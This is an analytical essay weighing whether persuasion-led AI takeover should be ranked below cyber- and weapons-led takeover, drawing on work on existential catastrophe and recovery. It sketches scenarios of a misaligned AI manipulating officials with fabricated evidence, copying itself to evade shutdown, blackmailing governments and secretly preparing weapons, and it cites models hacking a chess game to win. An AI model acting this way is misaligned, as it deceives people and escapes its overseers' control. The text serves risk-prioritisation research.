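# Reversibility and the priority of persuasion-led AI takeover

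## The argument for ranking persuasion-led takeover lower

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs. Researchers who study this usually have in mind a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might win power by physical force, by hacking, or by persuading people to give it what it wants. A takeover by persuasion looks the easiest to reverse, which suggests an argument for giving it less attention than force or hacking.

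Misalignment can arise from ordinary training, because developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out each behaviour by hand, and the resulting goals can differ from the ones they intended. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an overview from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two ways this happens. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their intent. For example, some models asked only to "win" at chess hacked the program so that it declared checkmate. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. One AI trained on a simple racing game learned to grab a coin, and it kept veering towards the coin even when that wasn't the shortest route, sometimes losing the race.

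The worry is about highly capable AI systems that make long-term plans, because money, computing power and protection from being switched off would help with almost any plan. Philosophers call pursuing such widely useful means a convergent instrumental goal, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophical paper on the alignment of advanced AI, counts accumulating power as one. The paper finds it especially plausible that a takeover would be an ethical catastrophe if humanity lost control over its own future. Humanity could lose that control without anyone dying or any use of force. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control to AI systems as loss of control, alongside cases where the systems actively undermine the measures meant to contain them.

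### Three routes to power

80,000 Hours lists several tactics a power-seeking AI could use, including recruiting human allies through persuasion or deception, hacking critical infrastructure, and developing bioweapons or seizing automated weapons. TakeoverBench has a separate takeover narrative for persuasion, *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*.

A **persuasion-led takeover** is one in which a misaligned AI gains decisive power mainly by changing what people believe, want or agree to do. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 online post, describes a busy politician with an AI adviser whose advice is nearly always right. Over a month, the AI builds a case that her longest-serving human adviser is undermining her. A think-tank report fabricated by an AI supports the claim, as do hundreds of emails from constituents, some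 real and some synthetic. When she asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI shows her the weakest counterarguments it can find. The post argues that an AI would not need to convince anyone of absurdities, only of claims slightly outside what people currently accept. If we extend the scenario, the politician dismisses her adviser, and the same thing happens in other ministries, in the army and in the companies that build AI, with every dismissal and appointment going through the proper channels. After some years, the AI steers the judgement of everyone whose judgement matters.

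In a **cyber-led takeover**, the AI gains decisive power mainly by breaking into, seizing or disabling computer systems. Suppose an AI working as a software engineer finds flaws in the systems that run banks, data centres and electricity grids. It copies itself onto machines its developers do not control and steals money to rent more. When the developers try to shut it down, it blacks out a region and threatens to do the same to another, and governments give way. Human hackers have already done small parts of this. In an older article on how an AI could take power, 80,000 Hours notes that the Stuxnet virus destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges in 2010, even though they had no connection to the internet, and that a Russian hack caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2016.

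A **weapons-led takeover**, also called the kinetic route, relies mainly on physical force, including biological weapons. The same article retells a scenario from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Researchers test a new AI in an isolated environment, find nothing wrong and connect it to the internet. The economy grows and the researchers win acclaim. Meanwhile, the AI secretly prepares, perhaps by making a biological or chemical weapon, and one day everyone in the world dies. In other versions some people survive, for example if the AI controls autonomous drones and a mass surveillance system.

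These are ideal types. 80,000 Hours points out that the techniques could all interact. For example, an AI might hack a military system to get at its weapons, or persuade a laboratory to make a pathogen. Because the definitions include the word "mainly", a mixed case is classified by whichever method contributed most to the takeover, which will sometimes be a judgement call.

Someone might also doubt that a world with humans in every office counts as an AI takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that it does in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) and the discussion that followed. He imagined a very persuasive AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips, the field's stock example of a worthless goal, and that talks a group of humans into conquering the rest on its behalf. Humans do the fighting, operate the control panels, work in the research laboratories and manage the money. From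 outside, it looks like one group of people defeating another, as has happened many times before. Kokotajlo still calls it an AI takeover because the people are ultimately doing the AI's bidding.

He then removed the scheming AI from the story and left only a persuasion tool. Some people try it on themselves as a joke, come to value paperclips, and keep using it so that their new values never drift. He thought this second story "super unrealistic", though he did expect many people to use such tools to harden beliefs they already hold. It also falls outside the definition of persuasion-led takeover used here, since no misaligned AI is pursuing anything. The first story fits the definition, and its takeover would be harder to notice and reverse because a list of who holds power would contain only human names.

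### Why rank the risks at all

Few people work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 did in 2022, a 2025 analysis put the number at 1,100, and 80,000 Hours now guesses a few thousand. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs between 3,000 and 4,000 people. A researcher who spends a year on detecting manipulation can't spend that year on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and a funder who pays for one has less left for the other. Ranking existential risks (roughly, risks of destroying most of humanity's long-term potential) lets people make that choice openly. People who refuse to rank the risks still divide time and money among them, but can't explain why they divide them as they do.

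Standard risk management follows the same approach. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites two widely used guides. The AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes that organisations have to triage because resources are finite and risks differ in severity. ISO 31000, an international standard, advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then spending on each in proportion to its expected harm. "Priority" here means a risk's claim on the next unit of money or effort, compared with other risks.

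### The argument

With that in place, the case for ranking persuasion lower takes four premises:

1. Power won by persuasion is more likely to be undone than power won by cyber attack or weapons.
2. The more likely a catastrophe is to be undone, the less expected value it destroys.
3. Of two risks equally probable and equally costly to reduce, the one that destroys less expected value deserves lower priority.
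4. The routes are alike enough in probability and cost.

So persuasion-led takeover deserves lower priority.

Expected value is an average weighted by probability: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its chance of happening, and add up the results. Say that a good long-term future is worth 1,000 units, and that a persuasion-led and a weapons-led takeover each have a 1% chance of succeeding. Say also that humanity would go on to regain a future about as good as the one it lost in 40% of the persuasion cases and 10% of the weapons cases. (All of these numbers are illustrative.) The expected losses are then:

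- persuasion: 1% × 60% × 1,000 = 6 units
- weapons: 1% × 90% × 1,000 = 9 units

If the same sum would halve the probability of either takeover, it saves 3 units when spent on preventing persuasion-led takeover and 4.5 when spent on preventing weapons-led takeover, so the next grant should go to work on weapons.

The example also shows that the conclusion is modest. Persuasion's claim on the next grant is two-thirds as strong as that of weapons, which may still be very strong. A bigger gap between the recovery probabilities would lower persuasion's priority further, and if there were no gap, the argument would give no reason to rank persuasion lower.

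The argument is appealing mostly because its first premise fits common sense. A successful bioweapon may leave nobody alive to recover. A cyber-led takeover might leave most people alive but without dependable electricity, payments or communications, and the AI would control the systems they needed to organise against it. A persuasion-led takeover need not kill anyone. The power stations, hospitals and courts would still be standing, with the same staff, and if the AI rules only because people go along with it, they can stop. People do change their minds about those they follow, as when voters throw out governments they once cheered or believers leave sects.

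### What each premise leaves open

That picture is plausible, but it assumes that people can undo a takeover. 80,000 Hours calls the loss of control to vastly more capable systems a "one-way transition", after which humanity can no longer shape its future, and on that view it makes no difference how the AI took over. Official definitions disagree about whether the loss is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared earlier definitions and found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, whereas the Singapore Consensus and the previous International AI Safety Report described it as having no clear way back. They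 also left human disempowerment out of their own classification because they considered it too uncertain, yet disempowerment without extinction is what a persuasion-led takeover would most likely produce. Definitions therefore cannot settle the factual question that premise 1 raises, which is whether the routes differ in how likely people are to reverse them. The answer depends on what each route damages, whether people whose minds an AI has changed would want to change them back, and how long they would have.

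Premise 2 is nearly self-evident once someone defines "undone" and adds "other things being equal". But "undone" is hard to define. People might remove the AI and still be left with a poorer or more brutal world than before, and it is unclear how much of that should count as recovery. Saeri and colleagues faced a related difficulty when they asked experts to rate harms on a five-point scale. Its top level covers both a million deaths and "authoritarian lock-in", a state in which an oppressive order has become nearly impossible to change. In a footnote they concede that the two may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths. Comparing a bloodless takeover with a lethal one requires some way to weigh lock-in against deaths.

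Premise 3 is open to question because priority may depend on more than probability, cost and expected value. Work on one risk sometimes reduces another, and a population that an AI has misled may be worse at noticing a cyber attack or an outbreak. A funder who looked only at the losses from each risk separately would miss these effects. The premise stays true if "expected value" includes all of them, but it is then much harder to calculate than it was above.

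The argument also depends heavily on its remaining claim, that the routes are alike in probability and cost. If a persuasion-led takeover were three times as likely as a weapons-led one, the ranking in the example would reverse, since 18 units is more than 9. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts gave "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current practice continues, but that category combines persuasion and manipulation with cyber-offence and weapons development, so the figure can't be used to compare the routes. Estimates for takeover as a whole are little better. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers of his 2021 report for the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, according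 to 80,000 Hours.

Kokotajlo expected in 2020 that persuasion tools would improve gradually and that defences would improve with them, for an overall shift that "isn't huge". *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is more pessimistic. It predicts that officials will have strong reasons to trust an adviser that is usually right, and that those who hold back will lose out to those who don't. But Kokotajlo was writing mostly about tools that people use, while the later post is about a capable AI with its own aims. It is also uncertain how much effort prevention would take.

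### The argument from timing

Another argument for ranking persuasion-led takeover lower does not rely on expected value in the same way. It holds that irreversible risks should be dealt with first because reversible ones can be dealt with later. No later effort can help if an engineered pandemic kills everyone, but if an AI gains power through persuasion and people can still remove it, they can use whatever knowledge and money they have gained in the meantime to do so.

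This is a claim about the order of work. A funder could hold that persuasion and weapons deserve equal spending over the next twenty years and still want to spend the weapons money first. Specialists in emergency response already sort cases similarly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies incidents by whether control is extremely costly or impossible to regain, and argues that catastrophic and existential cases merit a different urgency from the rest. Where persuasion belongs in such schemes is also a practical question, because OpenAI has dropped it from the risks its safety framework tracks.

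In this argument, "later" can mean before or after a takeover. People might postpone prevention and start serious work on persuasion in, say, ten years, which is safe only if no persuasive AI attempts a takeover before then. Or they might let the takeover happen and rely on repairing the damage, which requires someone to be left who notices that something went wrong, wants to fix it and still has the means to do so.

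## When a catastrophe counts as recoverable

Philosophers define existential catastrophe in two main ways. Some require permanence, so an event that humanity recovers from was never an existential catastrophe. Others measure how much expected value an event removes, so any chance of recovery makes the loss smaller. Measuring expected value suits the argument about persuasion better, but it also exposes the weak points of premise 2, the claim that a catastrophe destroys less expected value the more likely it is to be undone.

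"Undoing" a takeover can mean correction or recovery. In a **correction**, people notice that the takeover was a mistake or a wrong and remove the AI or its allies from power. In a **recovery**, humanity regains a future about as good as the one it lost. The **recovery probability** is the chance of recovery after a takeover succeeds. Recovery normally requires correction, but may not follow from it.

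### Permanent loss of potential

The most cited definition comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). An existential risk, he wrote, threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, short of that, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He sorted such risks into four classes:

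- human extinction
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity (roughly, the most advanced technology that is feasible)
- flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but in a way that irreparably wastes most of its promise
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good

Stagnation need not look like a disaster. It includes what Bostrom called plateauing, in which progress levels off. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that this could happen somewhat above today's level. A persuasion-led takeover could end in stagnation or flawed realisation without anyone dying.

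*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord defines potential as all the futures still open to humanity, including those that need technology nobody has invented yet. Losing it means getting locked into a bad set of futures. He distinguishes three kinds of loss: extinction, unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation) and unrecoverable dystopia (a world where civilisation survives in a form with little or no value).

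An existential catastrophe is a permanent loss of humanity's potential, so recoverability is a yes-or-no matter. If humanity recovers from a catastrophe, its potential survived and the catastrophe was not existential. Premise 1 of the argument then means that persuasion-led takeovers are less likely than other takeovers to be existential catastrophes at all.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) pointed out a problem with this. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since we have the same reasons to prevent it. But if we call it one and humanity escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. In his later book, Ord settled the matter by stipulation. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he counts destruction as nearly complete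 where "some remote chance of recovery" remains, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague. That deals with a 1% chance of escape but helps little with a 30% or 40% chance, which is the range that matters if persuasion-led takeovers are easier to reverse.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, traces the difficulty to the word "potential". It might mean the value of the best future still possible, but almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom. A more realistic case is a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is as good as before, so in this sense humanity has lost no potential, although the takeover was plainly a disaster.

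Potential might instead mean the value we should expect if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this too, because in many of the catastrophes people worry about, humanity won't act well. Her example is a locked-in dictatorship, but the objection is even stronger for persuasion. A population that an AI has talked into supporting it could free itself just by changing its mind, so if we assume the population will act as well as it can, persuasion doesn't reduce its potential. Greaves concludes that "potential" only works if it means expected value, and that it is then clearer to define existential catastrophe by expected value directly.

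### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed this. They count an event as an existential catastrophe if it wipes out "a large fraction of expected value". Recoverability is then a matter of degree. Suppose the future is worth 100, and an event leaves a 30% chance of full recovery and a 70% chance of a future worth nothing. The event has reduced expected value by 70, from 100 to 30% × 100 = 30. (These and all later values and probabilities are illustrative.)

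If humanity recovers, expected value returns to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a large gain an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. If humanity instead loses its last chance of recovery, the remaining 30 is lost too. Humanity has then suffered two existential catastrophes, one at the takeover and one when it lost that chance.

Whether 70 out of 100 is "a large fraction" depends on the threshold. Greaves suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable, so this event would fail one test and pass the other. She measures the fraction against immediate, painless extinction:

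fraction lost = (expected value before − expected value after) ÷ (expected value before − expected value if humanity went extinct)

If extinction has a value of zero, the fraction is 70 ÷ 100. It can exceed 1 if the event leads to something worse than extinction. Someone ranking risks can mostly ignore the threshold, because a loss of 90 is worse than a loss of 70 whichever side of the threshold each falls on.

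One could also define existential catastrophe by the value an event turns out to destroy. A takeover that looked permanent but soon collapsed would then not count as one. This again makes recoverability a yes-or-no matter, but nobody would know the answer until the future had played out. It also implies that helping someone across the road was an existential catastrophe if it changed who was born later and so led to a permanent dictatorship a century on. Greaves thinks this implication may be strange but not mistaken, since nobody could have foreseen the outcome or acted on it. But anyone deciding what to prevent still has to work with probabilities.

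It is less clear whose probabilities should be used to calculate expected value, especially when the threat is persuasion, because an AI that persuades people also changes their estimates. If it convinces them that the future looks better than ever, the value they expect goes up even as they lose control.

Greaves discusses a related puzzle that she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance forms with reasonable hopes of winning within a lifetime. In fact, AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and discovering the truth would merely be bad news. Under ordinary conditional probability, however, the discovery itself looks like a catastrophe. Suppose the resisters think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and the future is worth 100 if they win and nothing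 if they lose. They expect a value of 90, but given proof of permanence they would expect roughly 0, so the discovery looks like a loss of 90. Greaves therefore uses counterfactual imaging, which evaluates what would follow if an event happened, holding fixed everything the event could not cause. Finding proof doesn't make the regime permanent, so the expected value stays at 90 and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

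Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, the ones that the available evidence supports, whatever anyone believes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Either choice prevents an AI from making its takeover count as an improvement just by making people more optimistic. With evidential probabilities, it also makes sense to use the evidence available before the takeover, since afterwards the AI may control much of what people see. Greaves has a separate reason for using earlier evidence, because once everyone knows that a catastrophe has happened, its probability is already 1, and supposing that it happened changes no probabilities.

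Greaves restores the word "permanent" in her own definition, which counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She adds the word to exclude cases like a sadist who creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which life returns to normal. The suffering might be as bad as extinction, but the future from 2200 onwards would be as good as ever. The condition doesn't seem meant to exclude a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling, which Greaves wants to count as an existential catastrophe. Such a dictatorship can lower the expected value of every later period even though it might fall, so recoverability is still a matter of degree.

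### Dystopias that people want

Under Ord's scheme, a persuasion-led takeover that leaves civilisation standing would be an existential catastrophe only if it produced an unrecoverable dystopia. Ord classifies these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, and the EA Forum's *Dystopia* gives examples of each kind.

An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. In a toy example by the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but no one can safely be the first to stop. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as arguably happens on a smaller scale in North Korea. A desired dystopia is one that most people living in it want. Ord's examples include a world that never recognises some serious injustice,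 a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion, and a world where people deliberately replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines cannot feel.

To recover, people in an undesired dystopia need a way to act together, and people in an enforced one need enough power to overcome those who impose it. People in a desired dystopia may already have both, but they have to change what they want, or at least come to doubt it, before their votes, money or weapons can help them get out.

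This is why the desired kind of dystopia matters for persuasion. A persuasive AI might make people glad that it seized their country, whereas an army or a hacker can seize one without doing so. The AI needn't persuade everyone, though. In Kokotajlo's paperclip story, it wins over one group, which then conquers the others, and for most people the result is an enforced dystopia. How easy a persuasion-led takeover is to reverse therefore depends partly on how many people the AI persuaded, and also on whether those people could come to judge their own world wrong.

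*Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* observes that perhaps nobody living in a desired dystopia would recognise it as a catastrophe, and that it need not involve any sudden rise in deaths or economic damage. Anyone who ranks risks by those measures would therefore miss it. It could be an existential catastrophe without being a global one, at least under the loose definition of Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, which would count 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage as a global catastrophe.

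How much such a world has lost depends on what one values. Ord holds that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved, locking in the present would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child may not suffer at the time but loses a great deal in the long run. According to the EA Forum entry, classical utilitarians might call it a dystopia if everyone lived forever as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because much more happiness was attainable. Someone with more modest hopes would call that a success. The two could agree on every fact about a comfortable, AI-steered world and still disagree about whether it needed reversing.

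### Four test cases

The definitions classify some cases differently. For simplicity, assume that humanity's future would last a million years and have a total value of 100, spread evenly over that time.

Suppose an AI takes over by persuasion, its regime falls after 300 years, and humanity recovers fully. On Bostrom's definition, this was never an existential catastrophe, because the loss wasn't permanent. Even if those 300 years were worthless, they make up only 0.03% of a million-year future. But if, on the evidence available at the start, the regime had only a 10% chance of ever falling, the takeover removed about 90% of the future's expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would therefore call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the regime's fall a eucatastrophe. Their description seems more useful, because it explains why people at the time should have done almost anything to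 stop the takeover.

A world could keep free elections but keep re-electing the AI's allies. Its lost potential should be measured by expected value, which depends on how likely voters are to choose someone else. If potential instead meant the best future still possible, this world would have lost none of it, even if voters never removed the allies, because they could do so at any election. If the allies have a 2% chance of losing each election, and elections come every four years, they have a 40% chance of losing at least once within a century and a 78% chance within 300 years. If the AI gets better at persuasion and the chance halves at each election, the probability that they ever lose is only about 4%. Elections are equally free in both cases, and an observer at the first election would see the same 2% chance, but in the second case the chance of correction shrinks towards lock-in.

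This case is also hard to date, because nothing in particular happens on the day that correction becomes unlikely. Ord deals with similar cases, such as climate change, by dating the catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the damage comes much later.

**A war kills 95% of people, and the survivors rebuild over a thousand years.** About 400 million people would be left. If they regain a future as good as the one they lost, Bostrom and Ord would not count the war as an existential catastrophe, though it would be by far the worst event in history. A thousand years is only 0.1% of the assumed future, so the expected loss at the time of the war depends mostly on the chance of rebuilding. If that chance is 80%, the expected loss is about 20% of the future's value.

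Many people will find it perverse to call this war recoverable and a bloodless, permanent dystopia the greater disaster. Their unease has a basis in moral philosophy. The definitions above use extinction as their benchmark, and Greaves notes that its enormous badness follows most naturally from totalism, the view that the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On views that give more weight to people who already exist, more than seven billion deaths may be worse than the loss of humanity's future. A ranking based only on the probability of recovery leaves out these deaths, which are permanent even if humanity's prospects recover, and in this respect it treats weapons-led takeover too leniently compared with persuasion.

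**A regime falls but leaves humanity on a permanently worse path.** Suppose people remove the AI and its allies, but the future is now worth 60 instead of 100, perhaps because the regime destroyed records or traditions that nobody can rebuild. This is correction without recovery. It is not an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, which requires that very little potential remains, and a 40% loss is too small to meet either of Greaves' thresholds. Convergence Analysis calls such cases "non-existential trajectory changes" and adds that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant. In expected value, a certain loss of 40 is as bad as a 40% chance of extinction. Anyone who treated the fall of the regime as undoing the takeover would miss this loss.

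### How far premise 2 holds

If "undone" means full and prompt recovery, premise 2 is simple arithmetic. Write V for the value of the future before the takeover, U for its value if humanity never recovers, and r for the recovery probability. Then:

expected loss = (1 − r) × (V − U)

As long as V is greater than U, raising r reduces the loss. The premise is less reliable when recovery is partial or slow, or when U differs between routes.

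When recovery is only partial, the takeover that people are more likely to correct can still destroy more value. Suppose that a full recovery is worth 100 and no recovery is worth 0. If humanity has a 30% chance of recovering fully from one takeover, the expected value is 30. If it has a 60% chance of removing the AI after another takeover, but the future after that is worth only 40, the expected value is 24.

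Slow recovery matters less than one might expect if the future is very long, as the 300-year regime shows. But if humanity had only 3,000 years ahead of it, the same regime would take up a tenth of them. Delay also gives other disasters time to happen. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a regime that lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and nobody survives. If the risk of extinction under the AI's rule were 0.2% a year, humanity would have about a 45% chance of dying out within the 300 years. An estimate of recovery probability has to include that risk, so it can't be based only on whether regimes like this one eventually fall.

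The value of an unrecovered future, U, matters too. The earlier comparison gave persuasion a 40% chance of recovery and weapons 10%, and implicitly set U at zero for both. With V at 100, the expected loss is 60 for persuasion and 90 for weapons. But an unrecovered persuasion-led takeover would probably leave billions of people alive, and their lives could be good or terrible. If U were 30 for persuasion, its expected loss would be only 42. If the resulting world contained so much suffering that U was −60, the expected loss would be 96, more than for weapons, even though persuasion is four times as likely to end in recovery. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* gives examples of how a world might get that bad, including a stable global regime that keeps billions of people in slavery-like conditions for generations, and a desired dystopia full of digital minds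 whose suffering nobody recognises as a problem.

So premise 2 is safe only if "undone" means fully recovered from, reasonably soon, and if unrecovered futures are about equally bad on every route. Premise 1 then has to use "undone" in the same sense, which makes it harder to defend. It looked plausible because voters throw out governments and believers leave sects. Those examples show correction, but they don't establish that what came afterwards was as good as what people had lost.

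## What persuasion, cyber attack and weapons each damage, and what can be undone

To recover from a takeover, people might have to restore five things:

- lives
- infrastructure, the systems that supply food, water, power, transport and communications
- knowledge, both what is on record and what people know how to do
- control of institutions, so that people again decide freely what governments, armies, courts and companies do
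- values, or what people care about and think right

These losses differ in whether and how they can be reversed. Engineers can rebuild a power station if they have the materials, skill and time, but nobody can bring back the dead. Recovery also depends largely on whether the attacker is still there. People have recovered from many disasters that ended, such as plagues and bombings, but an AI that has taken over can go on using its power. People would first have to take back whatever the AI still holds, and it may be able to stop them.

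The entries in this table are rough judgements about what each route would typically do.

| | Weapons | Cyber attack | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lives** | Heaviest losses, all final | Few at first, but many if food, water and power stay off | Few or none during the takeover |
| **Infrastructure** | Survivors can rebuild, perhaps over centuries, if the AI leaves them alone | People can repair disabled systems, but must win back captured ones | Intact, though it may serve the AI |
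| **Knowledge** | Some dies with the experts; books and machines partly survive | Skills survive; digital records may not | Records survive, but people may trust false ones |
| **Control of institutions** | Institutions collapse, or the AI rules survivors by force | The AI controls the systems that institutions depend on | The AI steers the people who hold office |
| **Values** | Mostly survive, but a rebuilt world may have worse ones | Mostly survive | The direct target, and perhaps the hardest to restore |

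### Weapons

Extinction ends any chance of recovery. But killing everyone is harder than it might seem. Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, looked at what would happen if nearly all the world's critical systems failed at once for more than six months. She considered three cases:

- If half the population died but infrastructure and climate were unharmed, extinction within about a generation would be "exceedingly unlikely".
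- If 90% died, with major damage to infrastructure and a severe change in climate, extinction would be very unlikely.
- If 99.99% died, perhaps from a nuclear winter combined with biological weapons, extinction would still be fairly unlikely, even though only about 800,000 people would be left.

Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She calls the work a first step and is more confident in some of its conclusions than in others.

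Part of Rodriguez's reasoning is a simple calculation. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group died out would be 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it would be 45%, and with eight groups of a million, 92%, but she doesn't find it plausible that groups so large would each face a 99% chance of dying out.

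Rodriguez points out that the calculation assumes each group's fate is independent of the others'. That is reasonable for natural hazards, because a drought in one region doesn't usually coincide with an epidemic in another, but it is a poor assumption if an AI is trying to kill everyone. Such an AI could search for the survivors or release a second pathogen after the first, and the groups would then die for the same reason at about the same time. Rodriguez also leaves out second catastrophes that follow the first. Her estimates therefore fit a weapons attack with no follow-up, for example because the AI's data centres failed along with the electricity grid.

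In that case, the survivors could start to rebuild. A Happier World, a video series that summarises a chapter of the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, gives the example of Hiroshima. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and at least partly destroyed 90% of the buildings. Within days a bank had reopened, some trains were running and water pumps were working, and within a decade the population had returned to its earlier level. But Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan, and after a worldwide collapse no undamaged country would be left to send help.

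In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) uses the pace of past development to make rough estimates of how long a worldwide recovery would take. Going from a pre-industrial to an industrial society would take about 500 years. Starting again from hunting and gathering would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These figures assume favourable conditions, and Jehn is unsure that the survivors would industrialise at all. The Industrial Revolution arguably began only once, in Britain, and people have since used up much of the coal that was easy to reach. Metals might be easier to get, though, since survivors could melt down what earlier generations had refined.

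These recovery times could depend heavily on how much knowledge survives. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, because it could copy technology that other countries already had. Jehn expects survivors of a global collapse to need closer to 500 years for the same shift, since they would have nobody to copy. If a weapons attack left even one industrial country intact, the 50-year figure might be a better guide for the rest.

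Survival itself also takes knowledge. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 men died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. She doesn't think most of humanity would share their fate, since one to two billion people are probably subsistence farmers who already know how to feed themselves. Specialised skills would be easier to lose. A Happier World says there is a decent chance that 80 million survivors would include some aircraft engineers and organic chemists, but a few experts can't do the work of a whole industry.

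A weapons attack might destroy institutions or leave the AI in charge of them. If it destroyed them, survivors would found new ones and could run them as they liked. If the AI were in charge and had autonomous drones and mass surveillance, it could prevent any organised opposition, and the recovery times above would not apply until someone removed it. So a weapons attack that kills 90% of people and then ends could leave a better chance of recovery than one that kills 10% and keeps the rest under the AI's control.

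A civilization that recovered its technology after a collapse could still have a worse future if its values had changed. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), thinks extinction after a collapse and an unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though he doesn't rule them out. In a comment on the video, he said the more important question was which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they could be much worse for future progress than today's. People who lived through a famine and fought over the last supplies might come to favour harsh rulers, and their descendants might inherit that preference.

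### Cyber attack

Cyber attacks can do two kinds of damage. An AI might disable systems, for example by wiping the software that runs a port or making a generator destroy itself. Or it might capture systems, so that they keep running under its control.

Engineers can repair disabled systems by reinstalling software from clean copies and replacing what broke, and they can operate some equipment by hand. Even the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed could be manufactured again. Rodriguez's first case is comparable because it also involves a shock to society that leaves infrastructure physically intact. She strongly suspects that some regions would keep their critical systems running even if half the world's people had died. Most of the experts she spoke to thought it exceedingly unlikely that all critical systems would fail everywhere, although a few disagreed.

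A cyber attack would leave more people alive to make repairs than the pandemic in Rodriguez's example. But it could hit many regions at once, because many countries run the same software. A lasting worldwide outage could kill about as many people as a weapons attack. In Rodriguez's first case, several billion people live at first on food already in shops and storage. After a period of hoarding and violence, a smaller number survive on these supplies for one to ten years. After that, she expects several tens of millions to live indefinitely by farming, hunting and gathering. A cyber-led takeover spares most lives only if people can quickly restore the supply of food and water, or if the AI allows it to continue.

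Systems the AI has captured are harder to recover than systems it has broken, because they keep working under its control. If the AI held the payment networks, telephone system and electricity grid of a large country, the lights would stay on and wages would arrive, but anyone who organised against it would find their account empty and their calls cut off. To remove it, people would have to find and clear every machine it runs on, then reinstall software they could trust, possibly without telephones or computers. They would also need to be sure that no copy of the AI had survived in a backup. Switching everything off would be surer, but a long blackout brings back the risk of famine, and the AI could also threaten to cause a blackout itself.

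People would have some advantages over an AI that had seized a country's grid. The AI would need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and human technicians would have to supply these until robots could. The technicians could weaken the AI by refusing to work or by cutting the cables to a data centre. They would also have reason to try, because most people in the country would know that something was wrong and want it to stop.

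A cyber attack damages knowledge less than a weapons attack does, because most of the people who have it are still alive. Digital records are more vulnerable. If the AI deleted land registers or medical files, officials would notice and could restore some of the information from paper and memory. But if it altered a small share of the records, nobody might know which ones to distrust. Living under threats may also make people more fearful or obedient, but the attack doesn't depend on changing their values.

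After a takeover by cyber attack, ministers would still hold office and might be as hostile to the AI as ever, but their orders would travel through systems that it controlled. Even a unanimous vote in Parliament to expel the AI would not remove it from any computer, whereas the same vote might be enough after a persuasion-led takeover.

### Persuasion

That difference is the best reason to think people could reverse a persuasion-led takeover. If the AI rules through ministers, generals and executives who follow its advice, existing procedures for removing them still work. But an AI that won power peacefully could turn to violence later.

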